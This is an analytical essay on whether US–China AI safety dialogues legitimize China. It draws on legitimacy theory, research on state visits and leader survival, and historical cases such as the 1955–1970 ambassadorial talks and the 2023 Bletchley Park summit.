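# What Kinds of Legitimacy AI Safety Engagement Could Confer on Rival States

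## What legitimacy, status and engagement mean

AI safety engagement is contact across borders about the dangers of advanced AI, such as systems that escape human control or help terrorists plan attacks. It can be a private meeting of professors or formal talks between governments. Most of the argument about it concerns the United States and China, because they build most of the leading AI systems and trust each other very little. Supporters say the effects of an accident with a powerful system would cross borders. One objection is that talking to a rival state about AI safety "legitimizes" that state.

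Nobody can check that objection until the person making it specifies what gains acceptance (the object) and who accepts it (the audience). For example, the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, has for years held a dialogue on AI and national security with Tsinghua University in Beijing. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the dialogue's survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust". A critic who says this dialogue legitimizes China could mean that Chinese citizens who hear of it think better of Communist Party rule. The critic could also mean that officials in Washington start to treat Tsinghua's security scholars as independent experts, whatever those officials think of the Party. The object is the regime in the first case and a handful of scholars in the second, and the audiences differ too. A survey showing that the Party had become more popular in China would not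 measure the scholars' reputation in Washington.

### Having a right to rule, and seeming to have one

Political philosophers mostly use "legitimacy" in a normative sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* explains that a state is legitimate in this sense if it actually has the right to rule or a justification for coercing people, though philosophers disagree about which of these the word concerns. A state can have effective authority without normative legitimacy, as when people obey it and pay their taxes even though it has no right to rule.

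A conference can do very little to change whether a government has the right to rule. If the Communist Party has no right to govern China because citizens cannot vote it out, it still has no right after American scientists attend a conference in Beijing. Someone may think the scientists were wrong to attend, but that is a judgement about their conduct and has no bearing on the Party's right to govern.

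So the objection must be about perceived legitimacy, which is an audience's acceptance that a thing is rightful or proper. The idea goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber, who considered a regime legitimate when the people involved in it believed it was. They might believe this because the order was old, they had faith in the ruler, or they trusted that the order was legal. Weber cared about this belief because he thought it made an order more stable than self-interest or habit could.

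In *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), the political theorist David Beetham called Weber's influence on the study of legitimacy "an almost unqualified disaster". Social scientists who followed Weber had come to treat belief in legitimacy as something that rulers manufacture. Beetham wrote that their view implies the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 because of poor public relations rather than how they ruled. He argued instead that power is legitimate when people can justify it by the beliefs they already hold. One of his examples was Britain's voting system, whose results had drifted away from the parties' shares of the vote and so from what Britons expect elections to do. He held that this had weakened the system's legitimacy before anyone publicly acknowledged it.

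Beetham set three conditions, which a government can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Rulers gain and use their power according to established rules.
- Beliefs that rulers and ruled share, about who may govern and in whose interest, justify those rules.
- The ruled show their consent through public acts that count as consent in their society, such as voting or swearing an oath.

GSDRC's *Alternative understandings of legitimacy* names a different failure for each condition: illegitimacy when rules are broken, a legitimacy deficit when rules no longer match people's beliefs, and delegitimation when people withdraw consent.

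The condition about consent bears most directly on foreign contact. In Beetham's account, an act of consent counts whatever its motive, and rulers can show it to third parties as confirmation of their legitimacy. But Beetham was writing about the people over whom a ruler has power. An American computer scientist is not one of the Party's subjects and has no consent to give, even if a photograph of foreign scientists at a conference table in Beijing looks as if it could serve the same purpose. A later version of his scheme adds recognition from other legitimate authorities alongside the consent of the ruled, a category that fits a foreign government well but a visiting professor rather badly.

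Claims about AI talks apply the idea of perceived legitimacy more broadly than Weber or Beetham did, since both wrote about power over people. Neither a Chinese AI institute nor a single researcher governs anyone, but foreigners can still accept or reject either as a proper partner. Beetham's warning about evidence still applies. He thought that asking people whether they believe in a power's legitimacy was the wrong way to find out, and that public evidence was better. A university that signs a partnership with a Chinese institute shows its acceptance more clearly than a dean who tells a pollster that he approves. From here on, "legitimacy" without an adjective means perceived legitimacy.

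### Recognition and status

Recognition is a legal act by which one state accepts another as a state, or accepts a government as that state's government. Most states recognize North Korea, and it has been a member of the United Nations since 1991. But few people abroad would call its rulers' power rightful, and hardly anyone counts it as a great power, even though it has nuclear weapons. Taiwan is close to the reverse case, since its people elect their government and broadly accept it, but only about a dozen states recognize it.

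A meeting about AI cannot give China diplomatic recognition, because Washington already recognized the People's Republic in 1979.

Status is the rank, or the membership in a group such as the great powers, that others acknowledge a state to have. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying in 2026, "The two AI superpowers are going to start talking." Bessent was ranking China with the United States, without giving a view on whether the Communist Party ought to govern. Many Americans consider China both a superpower and a tyranny, so a state can gain status with an audience without gaining any legitimacy there.

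### The claim in full

The claim that engagement legitimizes a rival has five parts: contact of type C by sender S raises acceptance of object O among audience A, with consequence R.

The sender is whoever makes the contact from the engaging side, such as a government or a university. "Raises" implies a comparison with what the audience would have thought without the meeting. If foreign companies were already willing to work with a Chinese laboratory, their willingness after a summit is no evidence that the summit had an effect. The claim includes a consequence because acceptance alone may change nothing, and critics usually worry about what the rival can do with it, such as attract partners or dismiss criticism.

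A human rights campaigner and a former trade official might both say that AI safety talks legitimize China, but each might mean something different by it.

| Part of the claim | The campaigner | The trade official |
|---|---|---|
| Contact (C) | Talks between governments | A public statement by scientists from both countries |
| Sender (S) | The US government | American and European AI researchers |
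| Object (O) | The Communist Party's rule | China's AI program |
| Audience (A) | Chinese citizens | Governments and companies in other countries |
| Consequence (R) | Less pressure on the Party at home | More foreign buyers for Chinese AI systems |

The campaigner and the trade official agree on the sentence but mean different things by it. To test the campaigner's claim, a researcher would want to know what Chinese citizens thought of the Party before and after state media covered a round of talks. To test the trade official's claim, the researcher would need evidence about purchasing decisions in countries such as Brazil or Indonesia. Either claim could be true while the other was false. Keeping cameras out of the government talks might satisfy the campaigner, but it wouldn't address the concern of the trade official, who might instead want the scientists to leave the names of state laboratories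 off their statement.

Contact can also lower acceptance. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for people who organize such meetings, warns that some outsiders could see the participants as "improperly engaging with adversaries", which would hurt their careers or credibility. A single meeting might therefore raise a Chinese scientist's standing among foreign colleagues and lower an American scientist's standing in Washington. Whether such a meeting legitimizes depends on the participant and the audience.

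Some complaints about contact do not fit the five-part form because they are not about legitimacy. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) discusses the danger that technology will leak to China during contact. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports dialogue on catastrophic risks but warns that the search for common ground "must not blind us" to how China views AI and its strategic importance. That warning is about misjudging China's AI program, and it would be just as reasonable if no audience became more accepting of the program.

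### Forms of engagement

Diplomats distinguish official dialogue (Track I), between government representatives, from unofficial dialogue (Track II), between people who do not speak for their governments. Contact on AI safety takes about five forms, which differ a good deal in how many people hear of them.

The least visible form of engagement is the closed meeting of scientists or other experts. Guest and colleagues describe meetings where most participants have a technical background, come from institutions in at least the United States and China, and speak in a personal capacity. They advise organizers to keep confidential who said what, and to consider withholding some or all of the names and publishing a summary afterwards. Participants who speak in a personal capacity can still have ties to the state. Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer government connections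 on average than American ones, and point to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which receives money from the central and city governments and also develops leading models. Outsiders can know that closed meetings happen without knowing much about what anyone said. NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), for example, described an informal network of them at think tanks and universities.

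Some closed meetings end in a published joint statement. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of four days of off-the-record talks in Beijing among former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry. The agreed text and the names of both delegations are public. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior scientists, also publish statements with the signatories' names. Publishing a statement gives outsiders a text to react to and publicly links named people to it.

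A multilateral summit is public from the start, and its guest list is news. The host, normally a government, invites other governments, companies and a few outside groups. Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park brought together world leaders, technology executives and a select group from civil society, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). The Independent reported that the summit included China over the protests of Liz Truss, a former prime minister.

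Contact between technical institutes involves the specialists who test AI systems for governments or with government backing. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, set out to build a global network of such institutes. China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) judges that Beijing backs mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions. Institutes may announce that they are working together and publish some results, but few people outside the field are likely to hear about a comparison of testing methods.

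Participants in an official dialogue represent their governments, and what they say can commit their side. The public usually learns that the talks took place but relies on each government's account of them. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that, after President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the Chinese announcement of new AI talks gave no details of their scope, while Bessent said they would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Britain also started a formal dialogue with China in 2025, according to AI Safety in China.

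These forms overlap, which makes it hard to trace an effect to its cause. An interviewee told DefenseScoop (2024) that without earlier Track II talks, AI would probably not have been among the seven outcomes of the November 2023 summit between the American and Chinese leaders. If that is right, closed meetings helped produce an announcement by two presidents. A researcher who then found that some audience had grown more accepting of China would struggle to tell whether the experts or the presidents had caused the change.

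## How contact could make an audience more accepting

Contact can change an audience's view only if four things happen in order: the contact takes place, the audience learns of it, the audience infers something from it, and the inference changes what people accept or how they behave. If American and Chinese scientists meet in Singapore and nobody outside the room hears about it, the process stops after the first step. If a newspaper reports the meeting but readers infer nothing about either government, it stops after the second.

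Corda and Casiraghi (2026), in *Even sovereignist rulers need foreign friends*, describe how meeting foreign leaders could help African presidents win approval at home. State media report the meeting, and citizens see that foreign peers support their president. The president hopes citizens will conclude that they should approve of him because the international community does. When Pope Francis visited Kenya in 2015, the local press treated the visit as a triumph for President Uhuru Kenyatta. Corda and Casiraghi also argue that a leader who expects a meeting to look bad at home will keep it quiet or send a junior official. They used data on visits from 1990 to 2022 to study which partners African leaders chose, but did not measure whether citizens supported a president more afterwards, so leaders may be wrong to believe that these meetings win them support.

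### Four inferences

Suppose an American university starts a joint project with a Chinese AI institute. Someone who hears about it might infer any of four things:

- The partner is secure in power. The university would hardly plan a five-year project with a director whom it expected to lose his job next spring.
- The partner is competent or serious. The university's experts have presumably looked at the institute's work and found it worth their time.
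- The partner is morally acceptable. A respectable university wouldn't associate with people who had done something terrible.
- Dealing with the partner is now normal. Other universities do it or soon will, so nobody will get into trouble for it.

People can draw one of these inferences and reject the others. A Pentagon official might decide that the institute is very competent and therefore want less contact with it. Normality differs from the other inferences because it concerns what other people do more than what the partner is like. A dean could think the institute is mediocre and its government is cruel, and still sign an agreement because every competing university has one.

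Some research on investors is relevant to inferences about competence and seriousness. Investors can't observe an emerging economy's willingness to repay its debts, and Gray (2013) proposes in *The Company You Keep in Comparative Perspective* that they judge it by the quality of the countries the economy forms ties with. Similarly, someone who can't evaluate a Chinese institute's safety work might judge it by the institute's collaborators. Measurements of moral acceptance or normality are much harder to find. The inference about security in power has the best evidence, but that evidence concerns presidents.

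### US presidential visits and the survival of leaders

Malis and Smith (2020), in *State Visits and Leader Survival*, argue that foreign leaders value a meeting with the US president so highly because it discourages their opponents at home. Opponents want to join a challenge only if it will succeed, but they don't know how strong the leader is. The US president has his own information, and he has a reason to avoid leaders who are about to fall, since they couldn't deliver what they promised in return for the visit. Opponents who see the meeting therefore infer that the president expects the leader to last, and some of them give up.

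The formal model has two players, a foreign leader and a citizen, who can stand for a protest movement or a faction in the army. Neither knows the regime's strength exactly. The foreign leader decides whether to visit, and the citizen sees that decision before choosing whether to challenge the regime. She gains δ if a challenge succeeds, loses κ if it fails, and gets nothing if she stays at home. If she thinks a challenge would succeed with probability p, she goes ahead when

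pδ > (1 − p)κ, which is the same as p > κ / (δ + κ).

If the punishment for failure is three times as large as the reward for success, she needs to be more than 75% confident. A visit that lowers her estimate from 80% to 70% would keep her at home, even though she still thinks a challenge would probably work.

The foreign leader spends time worth ω on a visit, whatever happens afterwards. If the regime survives, he gets a concession worth η, such as a vote at the United Nations. If it falls, he gets no concession and suffers reputational damage λ for having backed a loser. Leaving aside his own effect on the outcome, a visit is worthwhile to him when (1 − p)η > ω + pλ, where p is now his estimate of the chance that the regime falls. Malis and Smith show that their argument works even without the reputational damage, as long as the concession is worth more than the time. The foreign leader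 must also know something the citizen doesn't, such as what an intelligence agency has learned about the ruler's health, but he doesn't have to know more overall.

Nicaragua is one of Malis and Smith's examples. US presidents exchanged visits with the dictator Anastasio Somoza in 1967, 1968, 1970 and 1971. Top-level visits stopped after 1973 as the rebellion against him grew, but American aid and covert assistance continued until he fell in 1979. Malis and Smith conclude that US presidents still wanted Somoza to survive but did not want to be seen supporting him.

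To test the model, they collected the meetings that US presidents held with foreign leaders, at home and abroad, between 1960 and 2013, and matched them with records of when and how leaders lost office. The data covered 1,156 leaders, 6,023 leader-years (one leader in one year) and 955 removals. They controlled for trade with and aid from the United States, and for publicly visible signs of strength or weakness, including economic growth, the leader's age and recent protests. A visit was associated with a 51–70% lower risk of removal, depending on the kind of visit and the statistical model. Leaders lost office in about 16% of leader-years, so that reduction would lower a typical risk to about 5–8%.

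A 2019 working version, based on 1,062 leaders, gives the reduction as 60–70% in its introduction and 53–72% in its results. The better figure to cite is 50–70%, from the introduction to the accepted manuscript, dated January 2020. The *American Journal of Political Science* published the article in 2021.

### Selection, deterrence and legitimacy

Presidents choose to meet leaders who look likely to last, so Malis and Smith would have found some correlation between visits and leaders' survival even if visits had no effect. They call this selection. Deterrence is a separate effect, in which opponents hold back because they see the visit. The difference matters to objections to visiting a dictator, since only deterrence implies that cancelling the visit would have left him weaker.

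They give two reasons to think that deterrence is real. First, visits were associated with a larger reduction in risk in countries that had recently had strikes, riots, protests or purges. If this link existed only because presidents chose to visit leaders who were likely to survive, Malis and Smith argue, turmoil should weaken it, because presidents would more often misjudge who would survive. Second, the reduction was larger for coups and other irregular removals than for regular ones, which outsiders can foresee more easily. For trips by the US president, they estimate a reduction of about 83% for irregular removals and 58% for regular ones, though the first number is very imprecise because only 182 removals were irregular. They also tried to account for this selection by using differences in priorities between first-term and second-term presidents, with consistent results.

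It is still unclear how much of the effect comes from deterrence. The controls cover public information, but the theory depends on the president knowing things the public does not. A president with good intelligence might be especially selective during unrest, meeting only leaders he was confident would survive. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, President Obama avoided meeting Egypt's Hosni Mubarak, who lost power, but received King Abdullah of Jordan, who kept it. Such selection could produce a strong correlation between meetings and leaders' survival during unrest, even if the meetings deterred nobody.

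Timing could also make the effect look bigger than it is. In a summary for the journal's website, Malis and Smith describe the result in terms of the risk of removal in the same year as the visit. A leader whom the army overthrows in February has had only a few weeks to receive a visit that year. Overthrown leaders would therefore tend to have fewer visits even if visits did nothing.

If all of the effect is deterrence, it would still not be an effect on legitimacy. The citizen in the model never considers whether the ruler has a right to rule. She may despise him as much after the visit as before, and she stays at home because she expects to lose. Her motive is self-interest, which Weber distinguished from belief in an order's legitimacy.

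Presidential visits had their largest effect for leaders whose human rights records the United States criticized most. Malis and Smith think this is because a visit to such a leader reveals that American officials consider him an inevitable partner. His opponents can draw that conclusion without thinking any better of his record. Human rights campaigners therefore have some reason to worry that a presidential visit will help a dictator keep power, but it would do so without legitimizing him.

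Roseanne McManus's *Making It Personal* (2018) found that leaders' visits abroad between 1950 and 2007 helped to deter attacks on the countries they visited, particularly when the visitors also made supportive statements. That result also concerns strength, but *Does Public Diplomacy Sway Foreign Public Opinion?* (Goldsmith, Horiuchi and Matush, 2021) found that the public events around a visit raise approval of the visiting leader in the host country.

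### When a leader pays for the visit

Governments often trade visits for favors, and an audience that knows this has reason to doubt that a visit shows approval. In 2016 President Ilham Aliyev of Azerbaijan wanted a private meeting with Obama during a nuclear security summit in Washington. American officials asked him to release political prisoners in return. Aliyev released two, got a meeting with the vice president instead, and imprisoned two other activists a month later. An Azerbaijani who saw a photograph of Aliyev in Washington could reasonably have wondered whether the Americans had confidence in him or were only rewarding him for releasing the prisoners.

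Malis and Smith's later model, *Quid Pro Quo Diplomacy* (2024), deals with this problem. The larger the concession on offer, the more willing the foreign leader is to visit a weak ruler, and the less anyone can learn from the visit. In a simple version, a domestic opponent starts out thinking that a challenge has a 50% chance of success. The foreign leader privately receives a score for the ruler's strength, from 0 to 10, and a bigger concession persuades him to visit at a lower score. The formulas in the paper then give these results:

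| The foreign leader visits if the score is | Opponent's estimate after a visit | Opponent's estimate after no visit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more (small concession) | 17% | 58% |
| 5 or more (larger concession) | 29% | 71% |
| Anything at all (very large concession) | 50% | – |

If the concession is very large, the foreign leader visits every ruler, so the opponent learns nothing from a visit. The table also shows that not getting a visit can hurt a ruler, especially when people had good reason to expect one. Malis and Smith call a version of this the "diplomatic resource curse". A ruler who obviously has something to offer looks weak if no foreign leader comes to collect it, so he makes a large concession for a visit that then does little for him. He may end up worse off than if he were isolated.

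They also find that if opponents can watch the whole negotiation, the ruler does best to offer nothing. In the example, his chance of losing office is 25% if nobody learns anything new. If he offers a concession that leads to a visit at scores of 5 or more, his average risk rises to 29%, because the added danger when no visit happens outweighs the protection when one does.

The same reasoning applies to AI conferences. If people believe a laboratory got its seat by sponsoring the event, they learn something about its budget but very little about its safety work.

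### What an audience can learn from an invitation

Suppose an audience thinks there is a 40% chance that a certain Chinese institute is serious about AI safety, and a respected conference then invites the institute. The audience can use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, to work out how much more confident it should be.

How much an invitation should raise an audience's confidence that an institute is serious depends on whom else the organizers would have invited. Suppose 40 of 100 institutes are serious, and the organizers invite 80% of those and 40% of the others. They send 32 invitations to serious institutes and 24 to the rest, so an invited institute has a 57% chance of being serious. If they invite only 10% of the others, they send the rest just 6 invitations, and the chance rises to 84%. If they invite 80% of both groups, the chance stays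 at 40%, the same as before the invitation.

| Share of serious institutes invited | Share of others invited | Chance that an invited institute is serious | Chance that an uninvited institute is serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 84% | 13% |
| 80% | 40% | 57% | 18% |
| 80% | 80% | 40% | 40% |

An audience can learn something about a state from an invitation only if the invitation is selective. A seat in the United Nations General Assembly does little for a government's reputation because nearly every government has one. *The Company States Keep*, the book in which Gray develops the argument about investors, similarly examines when investors react differently to membership of good and bad clubs.

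Careful vetting probably makes an AI safety meeting more useful, but it also makes the invitation a stronger endorsement. An organizer who wants to avoid endorsing anyone could invite every laboratory above a certain size and announce that rule in advance.

An audience will also treat an invitation as evidence only of the qualities it thinks the organizers were looking for. If organizers choose a Chinese professor because he can pass a message to a ministry, a well-informed observer will conclude that he has good connections, but a less informed one may mistake him for one of China's best safety researchers.

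### Where the process fails

Secrecy is the simplest obstacle. *A global game of diplomacy* (Malis and Smith, 2019) compares open and covert support for a regime. Covert aid can make a regime stronger, but it does not deter opponents who never hear of it. A visit that everybody sees informs each opponent, and it also makes each one more cautious because she expects the others to be more cautious. A closed AI meeting has neither effect on the general public, but it can still influence the people in the room and anyone they talk to afterwards.

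Observers can easily discount contact that takes little time and carries little risk. They take a US president's visits seriously because his time is limited and he may look foolish if his host falls from power a month later. A short conversation in the corridor of a summit takes less of his time and carries less risk. An email exchange between two researchers requires almost no time or risk, and people email all sorts of correspondents. A researcher who publicly vouches for a laboratory's safety practices takes a bigger risk, because a serious accident there would damage her own reputation.

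Contact does little to change the view of an audience that is already sure. In the example above with careful organizers, someone who began 95% sure that the institute was serious would end up 99% sure, and someone who began 1% sure would end up only 7% sure. Chinese officials probably learned little about Xi Jinping's hold on power from President Trump's visit in May 2026, since few of them can have doubted it.

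A government can also explain publicly that it had no choice. The French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing later called his exchange of state visits with the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu an "unavoidable calamity". Someone who accepts that explanation has no reason to think that France approved of Ceaușescu. Brookings' appeal to mutual interest with Tsinghua is a milder form of the same explanation. But an appeal to necessity blocks only the inference that the government approves of the other leader. It may strengthen the inference that the leader is powerful, because calling a visit unavoidable suggests that the government expects him to stay in office.

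### Replacing presidents with computer scientists

Most AI safety contact involves people with much less power than a president, so an audience can infer little from it about how secure a leader is in power. In *Quid Pro Quo Diplomacy*, Malis and Smith argue that a visit from a US president helps a host far more than one from a Canadian prime minister because of the quality of American intelligence, not prestige. They derive this from their model and have not tested it directly, though the 2019 working version contained some support. In that version, visits to the United States did more for leaders' survival in office where the CIA had previously backed a leader in secret, and where American intelligence was presumably better. The pattern was not statistically clear for US presidents' trips abroad, and the accepted text omits the test.

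A professor of machine learning has no intelligence service to inform her, so she knows no more about the stability of the Chinese government than a careful newspaper reader does. She also loses little if a minister loses office soon after her trip. *A global game of diplomacy* would class her as an uninformed visitor, and citizens learn nothing from an uninformed visitor's decision. The finding of a 50–70% lower risk of removal therefore gives no grounds for thinking that scientists' visits help the Communist Party stay in power.

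Scientists are the ones with private information about a laboratory's competence. A professor who has read its papers and questioned its staff can judge its technical ability far better than a president can. If she is known to be selective, others have good reason to take her willingness to work with the laboratory as evidence of its quality. Its seriousness about safety is harder for her to judge, because she can check whether a published test is well designed but may not be able to find out whether managers would delay a product if the test went badly.

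A scientist's visit is weaker evidence of moral approval than a government's would be. A scientist who speaks in a personal capacity commits nobody else, and people may attribute her trip to curiosity or to a belief that the danger is urgent. Some will still conclude that she sees nothing wrong with her hosts, particularly if she has refused invitations from other governments on moral grounds.

Scientific contact may be best at making engagement seem normal, but mainly to other scientists. A researcher deciding whether to attend a meeting in Beijing will want to know whether colleagues have gone and whether it hurt their careers. She would learn little about that from a president's trip, and much more from a joint statement signed by thirty respected researchers. Each signature also makes it a little safer for the next person to sign. She could conclude that taking part has become safer without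 forming any opinion of the Chinese government.

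## Legitimizing the regime as a whole

A scientist can visit a laboratory in Beijing without forming any opinion of the Chinese government, but a minister who signs an agreement there seems to take a position on its authority, because an agreement between governments is of little use unless each can bind its country. A critic could argue that when the United States accepts a Chinese official's signature, it accepts that the Communist Party may speak for 1.4 billion people who never elected it, and so concedes the Party's right to rule.

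### Recognition and intention

Governments often need to talk to authorities they refuse to recognize. International lawyers hold that whether such contact amounts to recognition depends on intention. Ker-Lindsay (2015), in *Engagement without recognition*, quotes the jurist Hersch Lauterpacht, who wrote in the 1940s that recognition is "primarily and essentially a matter of intention" and warned against inferring it from conduct. A state usually recognizes another by announcing it, sending a letter or opening an embassy. As long as it keeps denying recognition, it can meet the other side's officials and even join the same treaties.

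President Kennedy relied on this rule in 1963, when critics could have read the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty as recognition of East Germany. He told reporters that the United States had no such intention, and pointed out that it had already signed an agreement on Laos alongside Communist China without recognizing the government in Beijing.

Some governments leave open whether they intend to recognize a new state. After Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in 2008, New Zealand's prime minister, Helen Clark, announced that her country would neither recognize Kosovo nor refuse to recognize it, and that its later dealings with Kosovo might imply its position. New Zealand formally recognized Kosovo in 2009. Ker-Lindsay calls such policies extremely unusual.

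Explicitly denying that a meeting implies recognition may not satisfy people who object to it. When Joe Biden, then the US vice president, met the Turkish Cypriot leader in 2014, he stressed that the United States recognized only the Republic of Cyprus. Many Greek Cypriots were still furious, because they thought the visit raised the standing of a breakaway state that only Turkey recognizes. To avoid such offence, diplomats do not call the Turkish Cypriot leader "President", and they often meet officials at a party's headquarters instead of a government building.

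Ker-Lindsay finds that meetings with junior officials can cause more trouble than meetings with leaders. A visitor can explain meeting the leader of a breakaway administration as part of a peace process, but by meeting its "Minister of Agriculture" the visitor treats it as an ordinary government. Governments make exceptions for security matters such as terrorism and organized crime, and AI safety would fit fairly well among them.

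### The ambassadorial talks of 1955–1970

The United States once applied the rule to China. In 1955 it still recognized the Nationalist government in Taiwan as the government of China, but it wanted the Communists to release American prisoners. That August, American and Communist Chinese ambassadors began meeting in Geneva. The talks later moved to Warsaw and ran until February 1970, totaling 136 meetings, according to the U.S. Department of State. The 73 meetings in Geneva produced one agreement, a September 1955 announcement about letting civilians go home.

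John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, told his ambassador in *Letter from Dulles to Johnson* (1955) that the talks with China did "not involve diplomatic recognition". The ambassador was to discourage publicity and avoid any issue that involved the rights of the government in Taiwan, though he could meet his Chinese counterpart socially. Yet the announcement that both governments released before the talks referred to "the People's Republic of China".

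In September 1955, *Circular Telegram 163* (Hoover, 1955) warned every American diplomatic post of a "widespread erroneous impression abroad" that the talks meant Washington was softening its opposition to recognizing Communist China or giving it a seat at the United Nations. The telegram doesn't measure opinion as a survey would, and its senders had an interest in denying any change of policy. Still, they probably wouldn't have sent it if they had trusted the legal disclaimer to control what people inferred. The mistaken impression was about American policy, though, and someone could expect Washington to recognize Beijing soon without thinking that the Communists had any right to rule.

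China's government apparently cared about the rank of the officials it talked to. In late 1957 the United States proposed continuing the two countries' talks at a lower level, China refused, and the talks lapsed until September 1958.

The United States recognized the People's Republic of China in 1979, nine years after the two countries' last ambassadorial meeting. In 1971, the People's Republic had taken China's seat at the United Nations, including its permanent place on the Security Council. China therefore has no legal recognition left to gain from an AI agreement with the United States.

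### Whether cooperation implies moral approval

A critic can reply that a government like China's should not have that recognition. The philosopher Allen Buchanan gives reasons for judging states in this way in *Recognitional legitimacy and the state system* (1999) and later work, where he treats recognition as a moral decision. For Buchanan, a state has recognitional legitimacy if it ought to count as a member in good standing of the system of states, with the rights and powers of membership. He separates this from political legitimacy, which *Political Legitimacy and Democracy* (2002) defines as being morally justified in wielding political power.

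In *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination*, Buchanan argues that a state deserves recognition only if it protects at least the most basic human rights of its own people, respects those of people abroad, and did not arise by unjustly displacing a legitimate state. He sets these conditions because recognition gives rulers standing to make treaties and to object when outsiders interfere. A government that grants these powers to a brutal regime bears some responsibility for how the regime uses them. Buchanan therefore argues that international law should aim at justice and not only at peace among states.

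Anyone who thinks that Beijing's treatment of the Uyghurs falls below Buchanan's minimum has a serious objection to recognizing China. It is much less clear that this objection applies to a meeting about AI, because the meeting gives China no power to make treaties and no protection from interference that it didn't already have.

The argument about the official's signature also rests on confusing control of a country with the right to rule it. Washington wants Beijing's promise about dangerous AI because Beijing can give orders to Chinese laboratories, and it could do so whether or not its rule was just. In his 1955 letter, Dulles complained of China's mistreatment of American citizens. He needed to talk to the Chinese government because it had the power to release them.

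Cooperation could imply more than this in some circumstances. If American negotiators agreed to stop mentioning the Uyghurs in return for access to Chinese safety researchers, Uyghurs could fairly object to that silence. AI also differs from a danger such as an asteroid because governments use it for censorship and surveillance. If two governments adopted a joint standard against the "misuse" of AI, and one of them counted a dissident's AI-written pamphlet as misuse, the other would have endorsed part of how its partner treats its citizens. This risk is smaller in talks about keeping AI under human control, and larger in talks about terrorism if the negotiators haven't agreed on who is a terrorist.

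Buchanan treats recognition as a single package of rights. *Justice and Recognizing the Rights of States* rejects this view and proposes examining each right of a state separately, which makes legitimacy a matter of degree. Signing an AI agreement with China would then concede only that China may make agreements of this kind, and its treatment of its citizens could still be judged separately. The concession is small, but a critic would be right to say that it confers some legitimacy.

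AI safety might even have a small bearing on whether a regime is morally legitimate. In *Reciprocal legitimation*, Buchanan (2011) argues that a state's legitimacy toward its own citizens depends partly on whether it respects the human rights of people in other states. If he is right, a government would lose some legitimacy by letting its companies build systems likely to kill foreigners. Preventing this would fulfill one of the government's duties but would not excuse abuses at home.

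### The invitation to Bletchley Park

Britain had recognised China's government in 1950, so the British politicians who opposed inviting China to the 2023 summit were not arguing about recognition. In June 2023 the prime minister's office said only that it planned to invite "like-minded" countries, and The Independent reported that senior Conservative MPs wanted China included. In September, during a row in Parliament over alleged Chinese spying, the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed that China was welcome. HuffPost UK reported his argument that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI if it excluded one of the leading AI nations.

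One of the loudest objectors was Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader. Hudson Institute's *U.K.-China Clash* (2020) identifies him as co-chair of the Inter-Parliamentary Alliance on China, an international group of legislators who want a tougher policy toward Beijing. He wanted China excluded because it was not part of the "free world". He said that engaging with it "only makes us look weak" and that the government's stance smelled of appeasement.

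Liz Truss wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, a week before the summit. City A.M.'s *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules* quotes her letter at length. She was disturbed that Britain planned on "welcoming" representatives of a state that had used technology to help oppress millions. She thought that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control, and that no reasonable person would expect it to keep any agreement made at the summit. According to Chatham House, she urged Sunak to work with allies.

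Neither Duncan Smith nor Truss described a gain in legitimacy for China. Duncan Smith worried that the meeting would harm Britain's reputation. Truss's complaint about broken promises would be just as strong if nobody thought better of China afterwards. Her objection to "welcoming" an oppressive state comes closer to describing one, since a welcome suggests that the guest is acceptable. But in the passages City A.M. printed, she did not say who would draw that conclusion or how China could use it.

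Sunak replied that there could be "no serious strategy" for AI without at least trying to engage the leading AI powers (Forrest and Devlin, 2023, *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*). This was an appeal to necessity, like Giscard d'Estaing's excuse for exchanging visits with Ceaușescu. Some of Beijing's critics accepted it. Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who wanted a harder line on China, called the invitation broadly good news, although he feared that China would see what everyone was doing and then do as it liked. A year later the Carnegie Endowment judged the decision politically difficult but correct.

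The government also limited China's part in the summit, planning to have Chinese officials on the first day only and to keep the second for like-minded countries. China Daily (2023), a state newspaper, had already accused the government of "flip-flopping" over whether to invite China. On the first day, Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, shared the opening stage with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The Diplomat's *To Prevent an AI Apocalypse, the World Needs to Work With China* records that China and the United States then signed the summit's declaration on AI risks.

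After the summit, Wu's ministry announced that he had attended the second day's ministerial meeting as well. The Japan Times (2023) reported that Britain had not listed China among the participants, and that China did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph. Admitting a Chinese minister but leaving him out of the pictures was sensible if the worry was that pictures make a regime look respectable. But Britain could not keep his attendance quiet for long, because China had good reason to announce it.

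### Names and titles

Disputes about a rival's standing can depend on exact wording. Early in 1954, the Western powers and the Soviet Union agreed to hold a conference in Geneva and invite Communist China. Their communiqué specified that neither the invitation nor the conference implied diplomatic recognition. According to Time, this let Dulles discuss Asian issues with Beijing without granting it the status of a world power.

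Later that month, Dulles's *Circular telegram* (1954) asked American posts abroad to stop journalists from writing about a "Big Five Conference", because the label "elevates position Communist China". Dulles evidently thought the disclaimer had dealt with recognition but not with Communist China's rank among the powers.

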